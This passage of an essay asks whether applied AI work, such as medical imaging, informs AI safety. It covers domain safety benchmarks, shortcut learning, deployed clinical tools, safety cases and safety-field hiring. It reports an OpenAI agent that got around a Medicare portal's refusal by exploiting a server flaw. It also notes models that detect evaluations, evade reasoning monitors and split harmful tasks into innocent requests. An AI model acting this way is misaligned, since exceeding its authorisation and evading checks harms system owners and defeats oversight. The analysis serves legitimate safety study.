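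The differences between fields are harder to interpret. Cartagena and Teixeira gave each field its own tools and definition of a forbidden action, which may explain some of the gap between education and human resources. The ranking of fields also varied by model. GPT-5.2 was safer with computer infrastructure (38%) than with pharmaceuticals (16%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer with pharmaceuticals (90%) than with computer infrastructure (49%).

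Claude had the highest score in every field, mainly because it often used no tools. In cases where a model used at least one tool, all six models were safe between 11% and 24% of the time. Safety that comes from not using tools would be of little use to a hospital that needs its model to look up records.

When Cartagena and Teixeira added a program outside the models to block forbidden actions, the models leaked less private data but attempted forbidden actions about as often as before. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put some defences in the surrounding system. Such a program also requires someone to know which actions are forbidden in each field.

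### Medical training and medical safety

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (April 2026), Nakao and Takemoto tested whether medical training makes a model safer around patients. They asked 72 models to direct a robot in a simulated hospital room and gave each one 270 instructions that violated medical ethics, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses broke the ethical rules.

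Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones, and Nakao and Takemoto compared each with its original. Seven of the 14 were safer than their originals. The small version of Google's MedGemma, for example, was less safe than its general counterpart, while the large version was safer. The average improvement was 3.4 percentage points, well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.451). With only 14 pairs, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the results showed no sign of a large or dependable one.

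Developers had trained these models mainly to do better on medical tasks. Knowing what a drug does evidently doesn't make a model refuse to give it to the wrong patient. Newer models tended to be safer, as did larger ones among those with open weights. A hospital choosing a model for such a robot would have learned more about its safety from its size and release date than from whether it was labelled medical.

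### The cost of adapting small models

Fine-tuning a model for a particular field might also damage safety it already has. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on material from health care, law and finance, and measured how often they failed to refuse harmful requests. One model refused none of these requests even before the training. In the other two, the failure rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Google's Gemma-2, from 1.5% to 11.8% after health-care training.

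The effect on truthfulness depended on the model. After training on health care or finance, Gemma-2 became less accurate on questions that often attract false answers. A small Llama model from Meta improved slightly after training on law or finance.

Paramkusham then tried three ways of protecting safety during the training. None reduced the failure rate in the two models that had been refusing harmful requests, and one made it worse. That method mixed in examples from a well-known safety dataset, which consists mostly of helpful answers and contains few refusals. In a related test, training on such examples alone raised Gemma-2's failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%, so a hospital can't assume that data with a safety label will make its model safer.

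An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that legal training had made the Llama model fail to refuse 70% of harmful requests. The corrected figure was about 10%. Most of the responses counted as failures were refusals that the scoring program missed because it looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model had used a curly one.

### Safeguards that did carry over

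Other researchers have had more success with methods designed to work in many settings. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, studied attacks that split a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests. Their safeguard summarises the whole conversation inside the model before each action and uses the summary to steer what the model does next. They trained it with examples from one kind of tool and tested it on eight others, where attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time.

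The safeguard could carry over because it responds to the purpose of the conversation, while the model handles the details of each tool. But a new software tool is a smaller change than a new profession. A safeguard that detects an attempt to destroy files may not detect that an ordinary-looking prescription is dangerous to a particular patient. A hospital also could not add the safeguard to a model that it only rents.

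Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, dealt with different professions by starting from each field's written rules. Their method works in three steps:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and invents requests that would violate it.
2. Two copies of the model to be trained answer each request, but only one copy can see the policy. The method keeps the requests on which the policy makes the most difference.
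3. The copy without the policy learns to respond as the other would, until it follows the rules without having them in front of it.

The second step scores each request by comparing two answers, *a* from the copy without the policy and *b* from the copy given the policy. The score is *L*(*a*) − *L*(*b*), where *L* is the average log-probability per word fragment that the copy without the policy assigns to an answer. A high score means that this copy rates its own answer as much more likely than the other, so it has a lot to learn from the policy.

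Wu and colleagues tried this on one open-weight model in law, finance and medicine. A second model rated the harmfulness of the first model's answers from 1 to 5. On one set of tests, the average fell from 3.94 to 2.08 in law and from 4.29 to 2.21 in finance. On a medical test, it fell from 1.75 to 1.10. The model kept nearly all of its ability to answer medical exam questions. These tests used single written requests, so they don't show whether the model would act safely. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model's answers can be safe when its actions are not.

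The procedure was the same for all three professions, and only the policy changed. For Marta's problem, this means a researcher could develop the method using legal data and give it to a hospital, but someone who understands hospitals would still have to write or choose the policy.

### What medical data can reveal

The experiments on bad and good advice give some support to the view that Marta could do useful research from an applied field. Wang and colleagues learned about a general mechanism partly from health and car-maintenance data, and Rao and colleagues used financial data to question it. But both groups also tested their models outside the field they had trained them in. A firm that checked only medical answers would have found that training a model on bad medical answers makes it give bad medical advice, and it probably wouldn't have looked any further.

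The experiments also required little expertise in medicine or finance. GPT-4o wrote most of the bad advice, so a researcher could have done the work from an AI lab. Expertise mattered more for judging the results. Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, used tests in which physicians had written the standards for a good answer.

People who think the work belongs in the dedicated safety field can point out that OpenAI's researchers could examine GPT-4o's internal activity and retrain the company's own models, which outsiders can't do. However, some of the other experiments were cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira, who are independent researchers, paid about $120 to the companies that ran the models they tested. Paramkusham, also independent, used gaming graphics cards. According to Wang and colleagues, another team had produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights,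 small enough for an ordinary laptop. Marta could do this kind of research without a lab's help.

Her current software would be of little use for this, though. All these experiments used language models, and the persona explanation depends on a model having learned about villains and other characters from text, so it wouldn't apply to a network trained only on X-rays.

If her firm adopted an open-weight general model, she could experiment with a large collection of real expert reports, some of them wrong. OpenAI had to invent such a collection. She could fine-tune one copy of the model on reports with known errors and another on corrected versions of similar length, then ask both about money, law and power. She could also repeat the test with the same errors rewritten as questions and answers, since that format changed the result for Vetter and colleagues. She would need the firm's permission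 to use the reports and its radiologists' help to identify the wrong ones. But the result would be about how models learn from real mistakes, so it could interest a safety researcher who knows nothing about radiology.

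## What deployed systems have taught

Some failures appear only when a system is used in places like hospitals and government offices, where nobody chooses the conditions as a researcher does in an experiment. If applied work can teach people something about advanced AI that laboratory work can't, the record of systems already in use is a good place to look for it.

### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

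Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest such products. Optum sells it, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Outsiders can seldom inspect commercial software, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

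The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital used the prediction as a measure of need, automatically identifying patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asking doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Let *R* be a patient's score and *Y* some later outcome. The score treats the two groups alike with respect to *Y* if

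E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white],

meaning that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. When *Y* was cost, this nearly held. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. When *Y* was health, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The two results are consistent because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

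Obermeyer and colleagues also trained their own algorithms to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting cost. The top 3% of patients in its ranking accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm trained on cost.

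Doctors had the final say over many patients, but they corrected little. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, though HealthExec gives 84%. Other researchers have since used the case to develop earlier checks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the biased target using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. *AI and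 the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that an audit of the target could have revealed the problem before any hospital used the algorithm. It adds that nobody can know who will enrol until the programme is running, because enrolment also depends on factors such as trust and language.

People working on advanced AI already knew of the problem, because Amodei and colleagues had described proxy objectives in general terms three years earlier, but they could learn two more specific things from this case. The algorithm passed a standard check because the check used the same proxy as the training. The human reviewers were also a weak safeguard, which is relevant to any plan that relies on people to approve an AI system's recommendations.

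The researchers found the fault because the hospital had recorded blood tests and diagnoses separately from costs. Marta could similarly compare her software's findings with what patients turned out to have, instead of with the radiologists' reports. A lab has no such second measure for work that nobody can check.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a failure closer to Marta's daily work. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, then tested them on other patients.

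They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
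| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test but much lower at each of the two hospital systems separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Without using any information about the lungs, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test.

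A rough calculation shows why. If patients with pneumonia are paired at random with patients without it from the combined images, about 73% of the pairs have a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. The rule gets all of these right. In another 25%, both patients come from the same place, and the rule is right half the time. Adding 0.73 and half of 0.25 gives about 0.86.

The networks could easily have learned such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

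To test whether networks exploited this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients in each half had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two sites and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the second comparison is too large to be chance.

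This is close to the kind of general finding Marta would need to make at her firm, because it predicts when networks will rely more on an irrelevant feature. The explanation doesn't depend on lungs, so a general model trained on text from several sources could also learn to recognise the source and guess the answer from it.

Testing a network at another hospital won't catch every shortcut it has learned. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube, do well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Someone who knew how hospitals work would be more likely to think of this than someone who knew only about networks.

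More recent systems have had similar trouble. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a network for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, the model had missed two thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians can't judge a model's overall accuracy because they see alerts one patient at a time. An engineer who only answered complaints couldn't judge it either, so learning from a deployed system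 requires somebody to collect and count the outcomes.

### A general model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried using a general-purpose model to catch clinicians' mistakes. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may still ignore the advice.

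*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025, by clinicians with and without access to an AI decision support tool. Penda had randomly given access to about half the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who knew nothing about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

The study gives the relative reduction in errors, *r*, and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, *N*. If *p*₀ is the error rate without the tool and *p*₁ the rate with it, then *r* = 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀ and *N* = 1/(*p*₀ − *p*₁). It follows that *p*₀ = 1/(*rN*), which gives these approximate rates for the main period of the study:

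| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Rate without the tool | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The tool helped, but the doctors who rated the visits still found a treatment error in about half of those where clinicians had it. These doctors saw only the written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% had not improved when their clinician had the tool, compared with 4.3% when the clinician did not, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI paid for the study and took part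 in the analysis.

Local workflow had a large effect on the results. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. The reduction in the main period was about three times as large, with the same underlying model. Penda had meanwhile rebuilt the software to answer in under three seconds on average, because replies became slow when many clinicians used the tool at once. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, too late for a warning to help. Managers coached them to write during the visit and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues.

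Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the warnings right. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it. The final version checked each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

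One death shows how a model's correct answer can fail to help. A baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen came to a clinic early in the first month. The tool recommended oxygen, but the software did not reliably display red alerts then, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

Frontier labs also need people to act on alarms about AI agents, so they could use some of what Penda learned. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access, so it could compare unresolved warnings in both groups. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who could not. A lab could test a new monitor the same way before relying on it. But Penda's clinicians in Nairobi were making honest mistakes, and a monitor that works on those may do much worse against an agent trying to avoid detection.

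### Safety cases

Some older industries require a safety case before a system goes into service. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with that claim and break it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

Marta might write one for a hospital that uses her software as a second reader. Her overall claim would be that the software does not put patients at unacceptable risk there, and it could rest on these smaller claims:

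1. The software detects nearly all collapsed lungs. Her evidence is a test on the hospital's own X-rays.
2. A radiologist reads every scan anyway. Her evidence is the hospital's rota and an audit of past scans.
3. Someone will notice if accuracy falls. Her evidence is a monthly comparison with patients' later diagnoses.

If the hospital began using the software at night to decide which scans could wait, claim 2 would become false and the case would fail, although her test results would still be correct. Because the reasoning is written down, the hospital could see which claim no longer holds.

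Operators of British nuclear plants must produce safety cases that their regulator can challenge. A safety case describes what could go wrong, from a failed pump to an earthquake, and explains how each layer of protection would respond. Military aviation also uses them. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had one when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

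Researchers have adapted the method to frontier AI. If a model is weak enough, its developer can argue that it could not cause a given catastrophe even without safeguards, citing tests in which skilled people tried to make it do so and failed. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that restrictions and monitoring would stop it from causing harm, citing exercises in which another team tried to get a model past them. If neither argument works, the developer has to show that the model would not try to cause harm, which requires knowing what it would do in untested situations.

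The last kind of argument has no close equivalent for a reactor. Engineers can test many valves of the same design to estimate how often one will stick, and the valves work the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute has said that nobody can yet write full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than today's, because the understanding of AI safety is immature. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) quotes this statement in a review of 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that works on engineering safety.

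Coldicutt and colleagues expect the growing use of general models in infrastructure to create risks that current assurance methods can't handle. They question whether assurance can be reliable when models produce plausible falsehoods, their results are hard to reproduce, and some can fake good behaviour to pass a test. These problems make it hard to supply the evidence for a safety case, even if its argument is carefully written.

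A hospital or power company may not have the evidence either. In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, her summary of a review's findings, Coldicutt says organisations buying AI often don't know enough about its training data and supply chain to assess the risk properly. She also suggests that narrow AI and small models may be easier to assure. The review covers a wide range of harms, including pollution and poor working conditions, and relies partly on news reports and commentary, so it is more useful for identifying gaps than for showing how often they lead to accidents.

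Marta's experience writing safety cases would still be useful at a frontier lab. She would know how to find the claim an argument depends on, and might quickly notice when a colleague had assumed a model was safe because nothing had gone wrong so far. She would be less help in finding evidence that a capable model won't misbehave.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

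A Medicare website that gives researchers aggregate statistics refused an OpenAI agent some of the information. The agent then found a way around the refusal, as ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

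Emails and messages tabled in parliament show how slowly people found out about OpenAI's Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates it to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, the company emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

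Services Australia could have protected the site in ways that OpenAI could not. It could have found the flaw by asking security testers to attack the site, or moved the statistics off an outdated system, as the responsible minister asked afterwards. The site held no personal Medicare details, which limited what the agent could reach. The agency might also have spotted, in its own records, instructions that no ordinary researcher would send. Yet it noticed nothing for twelve weeks, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would examine why.

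OpenAI knew what task it had given the agent and could review the agent's actions. The agency, with only the server to examine, might have concluded that a human criminal was looking for patient data. Only OpenAI could search its other runs for similar behaviour, retrain the model or take away its internet access. It could also have monitored the agent while it worked, instead of discovering the breach in a later review.

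For people who study advanced AI, the important question is why a model with a harmless task treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. They couldn't answer that with knowledge of Medicare. But staff at an agency like this one could help protect people from such AI agents by securing old systems and recording attacks in enough detail for a developer to trace them. This work is mostly ordinary information security and would also help against human attackers.

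People outside the labs can learn from such incidents only if developers report them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027, along with a regulator that can evaluate models independently.

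### What everyday use may not reveal

Even a long record of safe use provides little evidence about very rare failures. Suppose a tool causes serious harm with probability *q* on each visit, independently of other visits. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* visits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% only when *q* is greater than about 3/*n*, so a clean record can't rule out a lower probability of harm with 95% confidence.

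In the Penda study, clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and no safety report described harm caused by the tool's advice. Even if staff had reported every harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,900. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean about 58 patients harmed. The study is good evidence that the tool doesn't often cause harm, but it would take far more visits to show that it almost never does.

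A developer can find rare failures more easily than a hospital can because it has many more cases to examine. If a model did something dangerous once in 10 million runs, a hospital that ran it 100,000 times a year would wait a century, on average, to see an example. A developer with a billion recorded runs would have about a hundred examples. But the hospital can more easily recognise harms that depend on local facts, such as advice to prescribe a drug that its pharmacy doesn't stock.

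A different problem is that some models can detect tests and may behave better during them. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a public account of the model's tests and risks, reports increased signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The X-ray networks identified hospitals from small details that their makers had not noticed, and a language model might identify a test from equally small clues, such as an implausibly tidy set of patient records.

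Evaluations can still catch bad behaviour, since the Medicare breach happened during one. But applied organisations may be able to offer tests that are harder for a model to recognise as tests. When Penda ran its tool silently, the model read notes from real visits, which contained nothing artificial for it to detect. With patients' consent and proper protection for their data, a hospital could let safety researchers compare a model's answers to real notes with its answers to invented ones. A large difference would suggest that the invented tests were misleading.

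Marta's firm could do this if it adopted a general model, and few safety nonprofits have a comparable supply of real cases. But the results would mostly concern mistakes and careless advice. Few cases in a clinic's records would give a model anything to gain by deceiving people, so good behaviour in all of them would be weak evidence of how the same model would act if a lab put it in charge of training its successor.

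## What surveys and hiring data show

If Marta applied to a safety organisation, she and the people hiring would both have to guess how much of the work an X-ray engineer could already do. She would also have to weigh her chance of getting in against what she might lose by trying. Surveys and hiring records can help with this, though much of the evidence comes from programmes that train safety researchers.

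### What AI experts know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning about their familiarity with AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

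One question was about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system that schedules trains and one that designs drugs would both fail at their tasks if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which is too low.) Slightly more respondents, 23%, knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well.

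Respondents who knew these terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) were familiar with the term, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

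Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. Alternatively, people who are already worried may be seeking out the research. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, including a passage on alignment and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and none of the texts changed opinions much. But a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing the research, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

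Field also quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch, such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts in safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. This seems right. Marta's years with X-rays give her no special authority on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but she could still be able to do safety research.

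The survey can't show whether Marta is able to do safety research, because it measured vocabulary. 43% of respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimisation" or knew only the name. The term means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, which is roughly what anyone training a neural network does. Many of that 43% had probably done it for years. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the name of the argument. Marta could learn the safety field's terms in a weekend, but learning to design a good experiment takes much longer.

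A more direct test is to give outsiders some safety work. In one trial, eight machine-learning consultancies, a kind of firm the safety field had largely overlooked, completed a three-day task in which they implemented a method for making a model unlearn things. Five earned a full or conditional recommendation, and three of those scored above 90%. The sample is small, but the trial is good evidence that ordinary engineers can carry out some safety research. It did not test whether they could decide what to research, because the method was chosen for them.

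MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people with about 100 research mentors in each round, asked applicants to rank several AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (MATS, 2026) reports that mentors shortlisted 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. The number of kinds of safety activity that applicants had taken part in, such as courses, barely predicted mentors' choices (AUC 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing). Applicants who shared the field's view of the risks therefore did better, but mentors may simply have preferred people who agreed with them.

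Among MATS fellows, a coding test that had predicted admission showed almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. All the application information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in three successive rounds. These relationships are weak partly because the weakest applicants never became fellows, which leaves less variation to explain. Even so, it is unreasonable to expect an employer to judge accurately from an application whether an X-ray engineer will make a good safety researcher.

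Some employers rely on vocabulary anyway. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. Five of those seven described questions about a candidate's values that depended on knowing the community, such as which events the candidate had attended or whether she used the right terms. If employers screen this way, Marta would benefit from learning the terms even if they made her no better at the job.

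### What employers say they need

Estimates for 2025 put the dedicated safety field at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from about 400 people in total in 2022. The figures are rough because they rely on a list of known organisations and staff numbers guessed from websites. One university centre, for example, reported about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10. The estimates also omit people who do safety research at organisations with another purpose, so Marta could publish such research from her firm without being counted.

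MATS has twice asked people in the field what talent they need. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other specialists for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They found the strongest demand for people they called Iterators, who can run experiments quickly and decide what to try next. Safety teams at frontier labs had a long backlog of experiments for them to run. Nearly all Iterators had first proved themselves outside safety, often as productive engineers in industry or academia, which is encouraging for people now in applied AI work. But someone hired from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training.

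The project began as a check on the common claim that the field's main shortage was of research leaders, which yams and colleagues found only partly true, and mostly in medium-sized organisations. By late 2025, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, a shortage of senior people had become the central complaint. A senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners well, so organisations turned away promising ones even when they had money to pay them. They wanted people who needed little supervision, and they trusted a respected colleague's first-hand recommendation more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and might not give much more to a letter from Marta's manager at the X-ray firm.

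The change between 2024 and 2025 may be smaller than it looks. Both reports summarise an interviewer's impressions without counting answers, and a different person conducted the second set of interviews. Existing organisations' answers are also a flawed guide to what the field needs. The 2024 report found little demand for people with new research ideas, and one reader compared its approach to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

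According to the 2025 interviews, frontier labs employ people who build safety measures into products, as well as researchers. Someone in this job might have to make a model produce fewer harmful answers without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab. Yet it requires senior software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. Applied work could therefore prepare Marta well for the job, but labs recruit heavily from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

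Automation may change which skills are worth acquiring. Interviewees told MATS that AI agents now write entire software features, and that experienced engineers benefit much more from them because they notice bad design. Beginners often accept agents' work that later has to be rewritten. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and place more value on judgement about what to research. That is a problem for anyone who followed the 2024 findings and trained to run experiments quickly. If the employers are right, three more years at the firm would help Marta most if she spent them deciding what to test and catching other people's mistakes.

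In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and found demand for other specialists too. Nearly half of the AI-lab vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board listed information-security skills, but very few programmes train people in AI security. In policy, employers seem to want experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy knowledge. An engineer who has taken medical software through a regulator has some of both. But the best public report on policy hiring that Żurek found dates from 2023. Żurek had also been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and a few other organisations.

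The supply of beginners is growing quickly. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, which is about twice the field's estimated staff in 2025. Some people complete more than one programme, but the field would still have to grow very fast to employ them all.

### What happened to former fellows

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work on AI safety. Żurek doubts that the figure for all such programmes is much higher and argues that it might be lower, particularly for short or remote ones.

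Even an accurate figure wouldn't show what a programme had done for its fellows. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Programmes choose able, keen applicants, many of whom might have found safety jobs anyway. In one MATS survey, 30% of former fellows said they would have taken part without pay. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who might have got there eventually.

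In 2025, MATS also asked former fellows what the programme had done for them. Of the 123 who answered, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé and 24 said it had given them professional connections. MATS warns that successful and engaged people were more likely to answer.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Most programmes already have the necessary scores, but their numbers are small, so they would probably have to pool their data. The results would also help Marta, who needs to know what happens to people who try and fail, because nobody has published that information.

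### Why an acceptance rate is not her chance

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek. MATS accepted rather more in summer 2026. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for each stage, from which one can work out how the average chance of an offer changed along the way:

| Stage | People | Share who later received an offer |
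|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 6.3% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 15.7% |
| Shortlisted by a mentor | 189 | 66.7% |

Each percentage averages over people with very different prospects. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.2% of people who had applied in an earlier round and 6.2% of those who had not. Returning applicants may have improved, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied.

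Research skills made up half of MATS's score for applicants in experimental research, but MATS multiplied that half by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Research that would have earned Marta ten points in a directly relevant field might therefore earn her six. Machine-learning engineering, probably her greatest strength, made up only 17.5% of the score. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* found that engineering skill didn't predict whom mentors shortlisted, while skill in mathematics did. The analysis covered only people who had already passed the earlier stages, partly because of their engineering, so it doesn't show that engineering is worthless.

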